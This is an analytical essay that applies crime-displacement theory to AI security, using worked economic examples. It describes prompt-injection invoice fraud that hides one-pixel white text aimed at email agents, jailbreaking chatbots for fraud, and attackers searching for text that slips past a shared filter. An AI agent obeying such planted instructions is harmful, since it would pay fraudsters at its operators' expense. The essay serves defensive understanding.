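# Does hardening individual AI deployments prevent attacks or merely displace them?

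## What are displacement and diffusion of benefits, and what would they look like for AI?

Crime displacement is a shift of crime to another place, time, target, method or type of offence in response to a preventive measure. Diffusion of benefits is the opposite effect, in which crime also falls among targets that the measure did not cover. Criminologists have studied displacement since the 1970s, mainly with burglary, car theft and street crime, because a measure that only moves crime benefits society much less than its local results suggest. The same concern applies to security for artificial intelligence (AI). Criminals attack the AI systems that companies run and also use AI systems as tools, and in both cases a defence can work well on one system but do little to reduce total harm.

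### A hardened email agent

*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an invoice fraud campaign that the email security company Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. The emails impersonated a cybersecurity company, asked for around $88,000 and went mostly to financial controllers. They also contained text in white letters one pixel high, invisible to human readers and meant for any AI system that might be reading the inbox. Earlier that month, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security firm Barracuda had also found phishing emails built to manipulate both people and AI assistants. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for this purpose.

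Suppose a company uses an AI agent to read invoices and prepare payments. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, email, files or code. Attackers use hidden text to target this agent with prompt injections, which are instructions placed in material that an agent reads and meant to make it act for the attacker. The company hardens its agent, and a year later successful attacks on it have fallen by 90%.

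The company can't tell from its own logs what the attackers did next. Some may have given up. Others may have sent the same invoice to a supplier whose agent has no such protection, or phoned the financial controller instead. Or nothing may have moved at all, because the sender had been emailing every company on a long list from the start and the others would have received the email anyway.

The agent in this story is one deployment, meaning a model as a particular operator runs it, with its own tools, permissions and defences. Another company can run the same model with looser permissions and be a much easier target. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, divides the security work between developers and deployers. Developers have to make the underlying model better at withstanding prompt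 injection. Deployers, who serve the agent to users, can add older kinds of security control, such as a sandbox that limits what the agent can access.

Hardening here means any measure that makes a deployment harder, riskier or less rewarding to attack. Operators and developers usually combine several measures, so an attack has to get past all of them to succeed. The International AI Safety Report (2025), a review of the science chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls these layered defences defence-in-depth and describes their purpose as limiting the damage when a single safeguard fails. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, a developer may train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and track its use after release. Some of these layers guard against the model's own user rather than the sender of the invoice.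 A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to give help its developer wants it to refuse.

### Five ways to move

The criminologist Thomas Reppetto listed five forms of displacement in 1976, and the list has hardly changed since. Each form has a counterpart in attacks on AI agents, though place and target need to be defined carefully.

In *Displacement*, Andresen (2010) distinguishes target displacement, where a burglar stays in the same neighbourhood and breaks in next door, from displacement of place, where the burglar goes to another neighbourhood. For AI agents, the closest equivalent to a neighbourhood is the channel through which an attacker finds victims, such as a mailing list of financial controllers. An attacker who tries the next company on the list has changed target, while one who stops using email and plants instructions on web pages that agents visit has changed place.

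Car thefts in London show what target displacement can look like. From January 1971, all new cars in England had to have steering column locks. According to *Situational measures and mechanisms*, a chapter in a crime prevention textbook, thefts of new cars fell from 192 in the 1969 figures to 47 in the 1973 figures. Thefts of older cars, which mostly had no such lock, rose from 725 to 871, so the total barely changed, from 917 to 918. The researchers who compiled the figures concluded only that the locks may have displaced some thefts. They were right to be cautious, because nobody knows how many cars thieves would have taken in 1973 without the locks.

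Police patrols can displace crime in time because offenders can wait until the patrols end. *Displacement*, Hesseling's 1994 review of 55 publications, mentions a five-week campaign in Plymouth that urged drivers to lock their cars, after which researchers found some evidence that car crime had shifted to the early hours. But locks work at all hours, so Andresen does not expect target hardening to move crime in time. The same reasoning applies to a filter on an email agent. Timing matters more when a person is part of the defence. If a clerk approves the agent's payments only on weekdays, an attacker could send a fraudulent invoice at the weekend, when payments go through without approval.

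Most security engineers would expect attackers to change their method first. Hesseling reports that after London post offices installed screens between cashiers and customers, some robbers began threatening staff with firearms through the screen, mostly without success. Similarly, an attacker whose hidden instructions are blocked by a filter can encode them in characters that the filter does not read. The October invoices used such an encoding, but it is unknown whether the sender chose it because of a filter.

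Finally, offenders can change the offence. *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022), an explainer from the European Crime Prevention Network (EUCPN), gives the example of pickpockets who turn to shoplifting when police patrol busy places. The AI equivalent would be a group that stops trying to hijack agents and switches to ransomware.

Hesseling adds that the forms can occur together. A burglar may move to another neighbourhood, use new tools and work at a different hour. The more of these change at once, the harder it is to connect the new crime with the old one.

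### What does not count

Some lists include a sixth form of displacement, in which one offender stops and another steps in. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* treats this as offender replacement and reserves the word displacement for changes offenders make so they can continue. The narrower usage suits the AI case because hardening an agent doesn't remove the attackers, and the question is what they do after being thwarted. By contrast, if police arrest the seller of a prompt injection tool and a rival takes over the customers, that is replacement, and any remedy lies in the market for such tools.

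*Situational measures and mechanisms* also distinguishes displacement from long-term adaptation, in which offenders slowly learn to defeat a defence and defenders respond with a better one. Car thieves, for example, learned to overcome steering locks, then found electronic immobilisers much harder. Adaptation is hard to separate from displacement to a different method. Roughly, a displaced attacker switches to a method that is already available, while adaptation produces a technique that did not exist when the defence was introduced.

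Barnes's *Defining and Optimizing Displacement* compares the definitions that researchers have used and concludes that displacement can look impossible, inevitable or anything in between, depending on the definition. One study of burglars counted a thwarted burglar as displaced only if another offence would normally follow on the same day. The broadest definition counts anyone who ever offends again. The sensible definition lies between these and treats displacement as a change of place, time, target, method or offence by which offenders continue after a preventive measure, whether or not they do so on the same day.

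### Benign and malign displacement

Displacement often cancels only part of a measure's benefit. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives the example of a measure after which crime falls by 100 offences in the area it covers and rises by 50 in a comparison area, a net reduction of 50. The displacement share is a useful way to measure this effect. It is the increase in harm elsewhere divided by the decrease in harm at the hardened targets. If all the offences are equally harmful, the share in this example is 0.5. If each displaced offence does three times as much harm as an offence it replaced, the share is 1.5, and the measure has increased total harm.

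The criminologists Robert Barr and Ken Pease introduced the terms benign and malign displacement for shifts in crime that make the outcome better or worse. Under Center for Problem-Oriented Policing guidance, displacement is benign if crime becomes less serious, moves to places where it does less damage, or is spread over many victims instead of falling repeatedly on a few. Andresen's example of malign displacement is car thieves who switch to armed robbery.

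For AI agents, whether displacement is benign or malign depends largely on what the next agent can do. Displacement is benign if attackers move from an agent that can pay invoices to one that can only summarise mail. It would be malign if they left a bank, which has a fraud department and insurance, for a small clinic whose agent can open patient files.

Displacement also raises a question of fairness. *Situational measures and mechanisms* points out that people who can afford security may push crime towards people who cannot, simply by protecting themselves. The chapter concludes that if the state instead protects poor and heavily victimised places, any displacement would tend to move crime back towards the better off.

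### Diffusion of benefits

For a long time researchers looked only for displacement, and when crime fell outside the protected area they attributed it to luck. Clarke and Weisburd gathered such cases in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (1994) and named them diffusion of benefits, which they defined as the spread of a measure's beneficial effects beyond the places, people, crimes or times it targets. They identified two mechanisms.

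One is deterrence, where offenders overestimate how far a measure reaches and so fear being caught where the risk has not changed. The clearest case is a fleet of 80 double-decker buses in the north of England. The operator put working cameras on two buses and dummies on three more, and vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet. Publicity helped, since the cameras had led to some well-reported arrests and staff had taken a camera bus round local schools. The children knew that the cameras worked, but not which buses had them. In a university library, an electronic system protected the books but could not detect stolen cassettes, yet thefts of cassettes fell as much as thefts of books. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that incidents at a group of university car parks dropped from 138 to 65 in the year after cameras were installed, with an equal decline in the one car park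 that the cameras did not cover.

The other mechanism is discouragement, in which offenders are put off because the crime takes more effort or yields less, regardless of the risk of arrest. Clarke and Weisburd's best example comes from a British housing estate whose homes had coin-fed gas and electricity meters. Where such meters are common, a burglar can break into almost any home and expect to find money. The estate replaced the meters only in homes that had already been burgled, yet burglary fell across the whole estate, because enough meters had gone that burglars could no longer expect to find cash in a home chosen at random.

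Discouragement seems more likely than deterrence to spread benefits among AI agents. Deterrence requires attackers to fear being caught, and a filter that silently drops hidden text gives them no reason to. An email provider that traced senders and reported them to the police might deter them, provided they couldn't tell which inboxes it watched. Discouragement would work as it did with the meters. The sender of a hidden instruction doesn't know which recipients have an agent that will obey it. If only one recipient in a hundred had such an agent, writing the instruction might not be worth the effort, and that recipient would be safer too. But sending an email takes far less effort than a burglary, so the proportion of vulnerable agents might have to fall very far before attackers lost interest.

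Diffusion and displacement can follow from the same measure. *Situational measures and mechanisms* puts the account in one line:

net effect = direct prevention + diffusion of benefits − displacement

A company that measures attacks on its own agent sees the first term only.

### Does crime have to go somewhere?

How much displacement one expects depends on what one thinks causes crime. In the view criminologists call hydraulic, the amount of crime is fixed, so suppressing it in one place makes it rise in another. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Don't be discouraged by the displacement doomsters* identifies two ideas behind this view. One is that the urge to offend builds up until it must be released. The other is that professional criminals and drug addicts need a certain income from crime and will get it somehow. Andresen compares this need to a diabetic's need for insulin,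 which stays the same whatever the price.

The rational choice view explains displacement by looking at the offender's decision. Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding crime displacement*, argued that each kind of crime has its own opportunities, drawbacks and benefits, which they named its choice-structuring properties. The view assumes that people contemplating a crime take some account of risk, effort and reward, even if they don't calculate carefully. A thwarted offender will then switch if another crime offers roughly the same benefit without much more risk or effort, and otherwise may well stop. On this view, opportunity partly determines how much crime there is, as well as where it happens.

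Andresen shows that the hydraulic view's own assumptions count against it. Only offenders who respond to risk and reward can be displaced, since those who ignored both would carry on at the same spot. But offenders who respond to risk and reward will sometimes give up if the risk is high enough and the reward low enough.

The most striking evidence comes from suicide rather than crime. In the 1960s Britain began to replace poisonous coal gas in homes with a non-toxic supply. In Birmingham, suicides by domestic gas fell from 87 in 1962 to 12 in 1970, which accounted for almost all of the fall in the city's total suicides. Other methods remained available, but few people seem to have turned to them. Clarke and a colleague argued that if removing one convenient means can have that effect on a decision as grave as suicide, it should have at least as much effect on theft.

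The criminologist Nick Tilley makes the same point with a thought experiment. If every lock, alarm and other security measure disappeared overnight, almost anyone would expect crime to rise. If so, the amount of crime is not fixed, and since removing security increases crime, adding security must reduce it.

That is a good argument against the hydraulic view in its pure form, but a weaker guide to the effect of any particular lock. The experiment makes crime easier everywhere at once, whereas a householder who fits a lock leaves the rest of the street as it was. One can agree with Tilley about crime overall and still think that most of the crime a lock prevents at one house will happen next door instead. Similarly, attacks on agents would surely multiply if every operator switched off its filters and permission checks, but that is little evidence of where attackers go when a single operator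 improves its own.

Barnes reviewed the literature in 1995 and found almost nobody defending the hydraulic view in print. Supporters of situational prevention (reducing opportunities for crime) had themselves set out the arguments for it in order to refute them. Field studies also count against the view, since they mostly find partial displacement or none. Its point about income is still worth keeping, because many people who attack AI systems do it for money. The Center replies that bank robbers, like everyone else, sometimes have to live on less. Whether AI attackers would do the same depends on what else they could earn, which differs from one kind of attacker to another.

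### Attacks on agents and misuse of models

The examples so far have treated the AI system as the target, but offenders can also use one to commit crimes, and the two cases need separate treatment. *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) presents Keith Hayward and Matthijs Maas's classification of crimes against AI, crimes with AI and crimes by AI. A prompt injection against an email agent is a crime against AI. Crimes with AI include fraud in which someone jailbreaks a chatbot to write convincing invoices. Crimes by AI, in which a system does something unlawful with little human direction, raise questions of liability that have little to do with displacement.

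When an operator hardens an agent against attack, displacement means that the attacker picks a different victim. The operator's customers are safer, but another company's may be less safe, just as a lock on one house may send a burglar next door. When a developer hardens a model against misuse, it mostly protects people who have never used the model, and displacement means that the attacker picks a different tool. A fraudster refused by one chatbot can try another company's, download an open-weight model, which anyone can run without the developer's supervision, or do without AI. The financial controller he is targeting may receive the same invoice regardless. In Reppetto's terms this is a change of method, and its harm depends on how good the substitute is. A clumsier tool may produce a fraud that fails, but the victim is no better off if the substitute is as good as the first model.

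A single crime can involve one AI system as the tool and another as the target. Suppose a criminal asks one company's chatbot to write the hidden text for an attack on another company's email agent. If the chatbot refuses, the criminal needs a new tool to attack the same victim. If the email agent ignores the text, the criminal can keep using the chatbot but needs a new victim.

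## When should an attacker be expected to move to another target?

A thwarted attacker has a reason to move to another target only if moving would benefit them more than the alternatives. The rational choice view implies this, but working out how much the outcome varies between kinds of attacker takes some arithmetic.

Suppose an attempt on deployment i succeeds with probability pᵢ, earns a prize worth vᵢ if it succeeds, and costs cᵢ either way. The average return on an attempt is then

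return = pᵢ × vᵢ − cᵢ

The attacker compares this with the return on other deployments and with an outside option, which is what the attacker would earn by doing something other than attacking this class of target, such as ransomware, a romance scam or a legal job. Some attackers can also make only so many attempts in a month, and they will use them where the return is highest.

Herley (2014), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, applied the same condition to crime against ordinary internet users. An attack is worth making only if the average gain, counting failed attempts, exceeds the full cost, which includes finding suitable victims and turning access into money.

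Hardening can change any of the three terms. A filter that catches hidden instructions lowers p, tracing the senders raises c, and a cap on what an agent may pay without approval lowers v. Fast repair also mainly lowers v. In numerical experiments, *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) found that quicker repair can shorten a compromise without making it less likely. The paper's model has one defender and one system, so an attacker who finds the system unprofitable stops searching. Studying displacement requires at least two groups of targets.

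### A worked example

Suppose groups A and B each contain 100 deployments. A successful attack earns $1,000, an attempt costs $20, and 10% of attempts succeed, so an attempt earns $80 on average. The operators in group A then harden their agents, which cuts the success rate there to 1%. An attempt on A now loses $10 on average, while an attempt on B still earns $80.

The first case is an attacker who can make only 100 attempts and has been splitting them evenly between groups A and B. Before the hardening, five attempts succeeded in each group. Afterwards, the attacker makes all 100 attempts on B, and ten succeed. The displacement share is the five extra successes in B divided by the five fewer in A, or 1. Group A's operators see attacks on their agents stop, but total harm is unchanged.

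If an attacker was already trying all 200 deployments, however, hardening group A does not move any attacks to group B. This attacker had 20 successes, ten in each group, and now drops A and keeps the ten in B. The hardening created no opportunity in B that the attacker was not already using.

Finally, suppose the attacker has 100 attempts but can't tell A from B. The average return falls to $35, halfway between −$10 and $80. An attacker with no better option will continue, and B will be harmed as much as before. But if the same effort would earn $50 elsewhere, the attacker will stop attacking both, and B will become safer even though its own defenses haven't changed.

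| Attacker | Successes in A | Successes in B | Total | Displacement share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 attempts, can tell A from B | 5 → 0 | 5 → 10 | 10 → 10 | 1 |
| Already tries all 200 deployments | 10 → 0 | 10 → 10 | 20 → 10 | 0 |
| 100 attempts, cannot tell A from B, could earn $50 elsewhere | 5 → 0 | 5 → 0 | 10 → 0 | −1 |

Partial displacement can occur under the same assumptions. If an attacker with 150 attempts starts with 75 in each group and tries each deployment at most once, only 25 more attempts can go to B. Successes fall by 7.5 in A and rise by 2.5 in B, so the displacement share is one third.

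The number of operators who harden matters as much as how well they do it. If a fraction h of look-alike deployments is hardened, an attacker's average return is 80 − 90h dollars. An attacker who could earn $50 elsewhere quits once a third of the deployments are hardened, while one with no other income continues until eight ninths are.

Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, derived a more general version of this result. In his model each thief keeps adding effort until another unit of it costs as much as a house yields. A single household among many can't change what houses yield on average. Its iron bars can only reduce what a thief takes once inside or send him to another house, which Shavell calls the diversion effect. When every household fits bars, the yield falls everywhere and thieves put in less effort, which he calls the deterrence effect. He gives an example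 in which one household's bars almost certainly send the thief elsewhere, while bars on every house cut the probability of theft by only half. So the operator of a single hardened agent may observe a near-perfect defence, most of which consists of diversion. (Diversion requires that thieves can see the precaution, which is why the authors of *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* chose to study a hidden device for recovering stolen cars.)

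The example assumes that every successful attack does equal damage. *"Eggshell" Victims, Private Precautions, and the Societal Benefits of Shifting Crime*, a law review article, argues that people who are hurt more by crime tend to take more precautions, so moving crime away from them can reduce total harm. Suppose a successful attack does $5,000 of damage in group A and $1,000 in group B. The attacker with 100 attempts still moves entirely to B, but the displacement share falls from 1 to 0.2 when measured by damage instead of successes.

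### The cost of moving

The example so far assumes that moving from A to B costs nothing. In practice, a new target takes time to find and understand. If this adds $30 or more to the cost of each attempt on B, the return drops to $50 or less, and an attacker with a $50 outside option has no reason to move.

In *The threat of crime displacement*, Eck (1993) proposed the familiarity decay hypothesis, under which displaced crime is most likely close to the original place and becomes less likely further away. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* explains why. Offenders know the streets around their homes, workplaces and friends' houses, and the routes between them. Elsewhere they have to learn which targets are worth attacking and how to get away. Skills also limit displacement, because most offenders know only a few ways to commit crime and prefer targets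 on which those ways work. Even a determined offender needs time to scout new territory, so there is less crime in the meantime.

For attacks on AI agents, distance between targets is better measured by similarity than in kilometres. A company on another continent that runs the same email agent with the same tools is a close target, because the same hidden text may work on it, while a different developer's coding agent is a distant one even if the company downstairs uses it. If familiarity decay holds online, displaced attacks should appear first among deployments that share a model, a vendor or a set of tools with the hardened one.

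Interviews with burglars suggest that moving to another target is a substantial burden. *Constraints to Burglary* (Bennett and Wright, 1984) drew on interviews with 128 people who had been convicted of burgling homes and were held in institutions in southern England. Only 43% of those asked said they would look for another target if something stopped them from committing a burglary. Some took the setback as bad luck and gave up for the day. Good alternatives to burglary can't explain this reluctance to move on, since these people were willing to risk prison for small sums.

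This figure shows that discouragement and the effort of searching matter on the day, but not what happens over a year, so it would be a mistake to read it as a displacement share of 0.43. Hesseling reports that Bennett and Wright regard displacement as a short-term process that belongs to the same decision to offend. Some of the burglars who went home presumably went out again the following week, and some of those who kept looking presumably found nothing.

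Over longer periods, burglars do seem to have limited capacity. Farrell and colleagues (1998) studied a police crackdown and follow-up work in Boggart Hill, Leeds, and concluded that the number of prolific burglars active there almost wholly determined the number of burglaries. Most burglars seemed to offend at a uniform rate rather than share a fixed number of opportunities, which means the area had more houses worth burgling than they had time for. Such burglars can move to other houses when some get better locks, but whether they do depends on how hard it is to move and what else they could be doing.

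Weisburd and a colleague give another reason why crime might not move. The same few addresses and street corners account for a large share of a city's crime year after year, which suggests that crime depends on particular features of those places. If the surrounding streets lack these features, an offender who can no longer operate at the usual corner has nowhere equally good to go. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing draws nearly the opposite conclusion about shopping malls, entertainment districts and drug markets. Offenders travel to these places because they know the opportunities there, and the Center considers displacement to the immediately surrounding area particularly likely because moving there takes little effort.

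The disagreement is about how good the next-best place is. A street drug market may depend on the city's only bus station, while a car thief can find another car park. Attackers of AI agents seem closer to the car thief. Many companies run the same model with much the same tools, so an attacker who fails against one company's agent can usually find a similar agent elsewhere. Weisburd's argument would apply to rarer targets, such as an agent with authority over unusually large payments.

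### Attacking everyone or choosing a few

Whether an attacker has capacity to spare depends on how the cost of an attack grows with the number of people attacked. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) calls an attack scalable if doubling that number less than doubles the cost. Spam is an example. In a non-scalable, or targeted, attack, each additional victim takes additional work, so the cost rises in proportion to the number of victims.

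Mass attacks reach far more people than targeted ones. Herley discusses a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, a criminal who spends an hour of minimum-wage work on each victim could reach 386 people for the same money. Personal attention raises the success rate. In one phishing experiment, 72% of recipients fell for tailored emails, compared with 16% for generic ones. But a 4.5-fold improvement can't make up for reaching about a millionth as many people. An attacker who targets individuals therefore needs victims who are worth far more than average, and Herley adds that their value must be visible from outside.

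Scalable and targeted attackers correspond to different rows of the table. The sender of a scalable attack has little reason to leave anyone out. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* quotes Herley telling a conference audience in 2010 that "you attack everyone as often as possible". If one group of recipients installs a filter, the attack isn't displaced onto the others, because they were already receiving the email. A targeted attacker has to choose victims, and can use the time not spent on a hardened victim to attack another.

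Targeted attackers won't necessarily move to another target. Wealth is so concentrated that fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average, so the next victim may be worth much less than the first. If group B's prize were $400 instead of $1,000, an attempt there would return $20, and an attacker who could earn $50 elsewhere would quit.

Finding the next victim is also hard. In Herley's analysis, attackers face the same problem as a doctor screening for a rare disease, where most positive results are false alarms. If one target in 10,000 is viable, meaning that an attack would succeed and make money, and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts to profit, then the attacker must find a visible sign that is about 500 times more common among viable targets than among the rest. The mammography figures that Herley cites give a ratio of about 14.5. If half of the viable targets then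 harden without looking any different, the required ratio doubles to about 1,000, and attacking the other half may become unprofitable too. This explains more precisely how discouraging attackers can also benefit targets that haven't hardened, and it resembles what happened with the coin meters.

Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) explains why most internet users come to no harm despite poor security. An attacker with a single victim may need to find only the weakest link in that person's security, but one who goes after a whole population has to make a profit across it. That attacker faces what the paper calls a sum-of-effort defence, in which everyone's precautions count. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million dogs costs far more than the accounts they would open are worth.

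These papers dealt with consumers' accounts and computers, at a time when tailoring an attack to one person took human labour. Herley calculated that personalising the spam campaign would have been profitable only if it added less than $0.00002 to the cost of each email. If a language model could personalise a message for a tenth of a cent, that would still be fifty times too much for that campaign, but negligible for an $88,000 invoice fraud. So language models are likely to make tailored attacks scalable first where a single success is worth a lot.

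### What automation changes

Automation makes it easier for attackers to switch targets, which should increase displacement, but it also makes their capacity less scarce, which should reduce displacement.

Attackers may move readily because they can automate the search for targets and copy one another's methods. An attacker's software can look for companies that use a particular agent, read the documentation and adapt the text of an attack. The software isn't tied to a home area, so familiarity should matter less. Attackers can split the remaining cost by sharing what they learn. Suppose it costs $5,000 to work out how to attack the agents in group B. One attacker making 100 attempts spends $50 per attempt, which cuts the return to $30. If ten such attackers share the result, the cost falls to $5 per attempt and the return is $75.

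*How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (Schechter and Smith, 2003) compares a serial thief, who robs one organisation after another, with a parallel thief, who automates the attack and robs many at once. It lists three drawbacks of automation: the software can't tailor the theft to what each victim owns, it relies on fixed assumptions about each victim's defences, and a large number of break-ins is easy to notice. An attacker using a capable AI agent can avoid much of the first two, but not the third. The risk of being noticed also limits how widely a technique is copied. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) assumes that attackers won't share their discoveries widely, because defenders could be listening and would fix the weakness. That seems too strong, since criminals sell tools to one another, but defenders can buy those tools too.

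The argument from capacity is that if attempts cost almost nothing, attackers will already be trying every deployment they can find, so hardening group A will not free any effort for use against B. Group A may also remain worth attacking. At two cents an attempt instead of $20, a hardened deployment with a 1% success rate still returns $9.98 on average. An attacker who was trying all 200 deployments would continue to do so, and successes would fall from 20 to 11 with no displacement. The attacker would not quit for other work either, because an attempt takes only a second, and a second of other work earns very little. So in the pure form of this argument, automation weakens both displacement and diffusion of benefits.

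But an attempt is only one stage of a crime, and if attempts take little effort, a later stage may limit the attacker instead. In Herley's account of bank fraud, stealing passwords is easy, but banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. Thieves therefore need money mules, people who receive a transfer and pass it on in a form that nobody can reverse. Each mule is useful only once or twice, and the number of mules limits how much thieves can steal. Suppose an attacker has unlimited attempts on groups A and B but only enough mules for ten thefts. Before A is hardened, five victims come from each group, and afterwards all ten come from B. Displacement is complete, as it was for the attacker with 100 attempts.

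The risk of discovery can also limit how many targets an attacker chooses. Schechter and Smith's parallel thief stands to lose the entire haul if any one break-in is discovered, so each new target endangers the loot from all the others. If all targets are equally valuable and each adds half a percentage point to the chance of losing everything, their equations imply that the thief does best by stopping at 100, even if further attempts are free. If 200 such targets are available, the thief has 100 others to turn to when a chosen target is hardened.

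Displacement also depends on whether an attacker can usefully try the same target again. Lohn observes that a worm or botnet usually succeeds everywhere or nowhere against a given target, because every copy attacks in the same way. AI could make each attempt different. Consider an attacker who can make 200 attempts and was using one on each deployment. If repeat attempts are useless, the attacker has no use for the 100 attempts that used to go to A. If each new attempt has a fresh 10% chance of success, the attacker can use them on the agents in B that resisted the first time, and successes in B rise from 10 to 20. In that case, only an attacker with no limit on attempts, who was already retrying B for as long as it was worthwhile, would have none to move.

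On balance, the argument from capacity holds for crude mass attacks in which the whole crime is automated, from finding the victim to collecting the money. It fails when a step after the attempt still depends on something scarce. Automation then makes displacement more likely, because the attacker can switch targets more easily but still has a reason to choose among them. Invoice fraud through email agents seems to belong to this second group. Sending the hidden text takes little effort, but somebody must still provide a bank account and get the money out before the victim notices.

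Markets can also displace attacks without any individual attacker moving. Herley notes that when automated attacks flood the market with stolen passwords or hijacked computers, prices fall. Conversely, if hardening makes access to company agents scarcer, the remaining access should sell for more, and new attackers may find group B worth attacking.

### When the attacker is choosing a tool

The same comparison applies to misuse, except that the attacker chooses between tools and the victim may stay the same. Mass attackers don't change victims because they are already robbing everyone in group B and can't find more victims there. Tools have no such limit, since a single open-weight model can serve any number of people whom other chatbots have refused. Whether an attacker changes tools therefore depends on how much worse the substitute is.

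Suppose a fraudster makes 100 attempts with a chatbot's help, at the same $20 cost and $1,000 prize as before, and succeeds ten times. The developer then blocks this use. A substitute that succeeds 8% of the time returns $60 an attempt, so a fraudster with a $50 outside option switches tools and defrauds eight people instead of ten. If the substitute succeeds only 6% of the time, it returns $40, so the fraudster quits and the safeguard prevents all ten frauds. A small difference in the substitute's success rate can therefore determine whether a safeguard prevents a fifth of the harm or all of it, though a real population of fraudsters with varied outside options would respond more gradually.

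### Where the model breaks down

The model assumes that attempts are independent and have known odds of success. Real attackers can use what they learn from one target on others. The conclusion that a 1% success rate makes group A unprofitable depends heavily on this assumption of independent attempts with known odds.

Suppose the 100 agents in group A all use the same new filter, and an attacker buys a copy to practise on. Lohn models an attacker who, after beating a defence once, can beat it every time. At a 1% success rate, the attacker needs about 100 attempts to find text that gets through. At $20 each, those attempts cost $2,000, which is more than one prize is worth. But if the same text then works on every agent in the group, each further use returns $980.

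An exploit's value to the attacker depends on how soon the defenders notice it. In Schechter and Smith's formula, its value to a serial thief is the expected profit from one theft divided by the probability that a theft exposes the method. If each use has a 10% chance of exposing it, the attacker can expect ten uses and a profit of $9,800, well above the $2,000 it cost to find. If the chance is 50%, the expected profit is $1,960 and the search isn't worth starting. So when attackers can reuse what they learn, an operator may not be able to tell whether they will leave from the success rate of individual attempts, and how quickly the defenders detect and repair a breach can matter more.

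The simple formula leaves out a target's reputation, which can also affect an attacker's choice. Robbing an organisation that investigates incidents thoroughly and warns others can cost a thief future income, even if the robbery succeeds. Schechter and Smith conclude that organisations known for sharing information are less attractive targets. They also point out that each organisation wants to be as late as possible in the thief's order of attack, because the spree may end before the thief reaches it. Stronger security can move an organisation later in that order, but it moves others earlier. Information sharing does the same, but it also reduces the number of organisations the thief robs.

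The model is least useful for attackers who want one particular victim. Schneier's *$3.2 Million Jewelry Store Theft* distinguishes attackers who will take any victim from those who want a specific one. Being a less attractive target than others is generally enough against the first kind. A state intelligence service that wants one ministry's files gains nothing by breaking into a less well defended organisation, so in the formula the prize is very large at one deployment and zero at the rest. If the files are worth $1 million, a 1% chance of getting them is worth $10,000, so a $20 attempt is still well worth making after the hardening.

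An attacker who wants a particular target changes method instead of moving on. Schneier gives the example of art thieves in California who cut through the walls of houses with a chainsaw, so alarms on the doors and windows made no difference. A change of method can look like a change of victim. An intelligence service that fails against a ministry's email agent may attack the agent of the ministry's law firm, which holds copies of the same files. The law firm would record an attack displaced from the ministry, although the service was still after the ministry's files.

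## What happened when some streets and buildings were protected and others were not?

Criminologists usually study how often displacement and diffusion happen by comparing crime before and after a measure in three places: the protected area, a surrounding catchment area where displaced offenders would be most likely to go, and a similar area further away that shows the background trend.

### Counting studies

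The first reviewers mostly counted how many studies found displacement. In 1993 Eck reviewed 33 studies and found signs of substantial displacement in about three (9%). A year later Hesseling found no sign of displacement in 40% of cases. In the other 60%, some crime may have moved, though not enough to cancel the overall benefit. Neither reviewer searched the literature systematically, so their samples may have been unrepresentative.

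Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed more than 200 evaluations of situational prevention. Of these, 102 included checks for displacement or diffusion of benefits, often several each, which gave 574 observations. About 26% of the observations pointed to displacement and 27% to diffusion.

The first figure is the proportion of observations in which some crime seems to have moved, not the share of crime that was displaced. It would be the same if one crime in a hundred had moved each time or all of them. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* adds that the two people who coded the studies recorded only whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. Many of the evaluations had designs too weak to establish whether either had occurred, and most gave no way to compare the crime that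 moved with the crime that the measure prevented.

Counting statistically significant results can also miss displacement altogether. Suppose ten towns fit better locks, and in each town burglary in the surrounding streets rises by 10%, with a standard error (the typical size of the error that chance introduces) of 8 percentage points. Researchers normally call a result statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error, so none of the ten rises qualifies. A reviewer who counts significant results will report that none of the ten studies found displacement. But the average rise is still 10%, with a standard error of only about 2.5 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

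A meta-analysis averages results across studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Guerette and Bowers had suitable data for only 13 studies. In those, displacement was partial where it occurred, and diffusion was slightly more likely than displacement.

### Pooling results

In 2011 Bowers and colleagues pooled studies of policing that concentrates on particular places through extra patrols, crackdowns or problem-oriented policing, in which officers try to change the conditions behind a recurring crime. Sixteen evaluations had usable data. Crime fell in the targeted areas, and the surrounding areas were at least as likely to benefit as to suffer. Benefits were most likely to spread where police had used problem-oriented methods and where researchers had used randomised experiments. The result for randomised experiments suggests that poor study design doesn't explain the spread.

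Most of these studies looked only a block or two beyond the target, so offenders could have moved further without anyone noticing. A review published in 2014 therefore examined measures that covered medium-sized or large areas. It found 43 studies, none of them randomised, and pooled the results of 20. Crime fell in the targeted areas, with no significant displacement or diffusion overall.

The largest review concerns hot spots policing, in which police concentrate on the few small places where much of a city's crime happens. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) found 65 studies containing 78 tests, and 27 of the studies were randomised experiments. Crime or disorder fell noticeably in 62 of the tests. The average reduction was small, and smaller still in the randomised experiments, but neighbouring streets tended to become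 safer too. *Does Hot Spots Policing Have Meaningful Impacts on Crime?* (2026), which uses a different measure of effect size, estimates a much larger impact than earlier reviews did.

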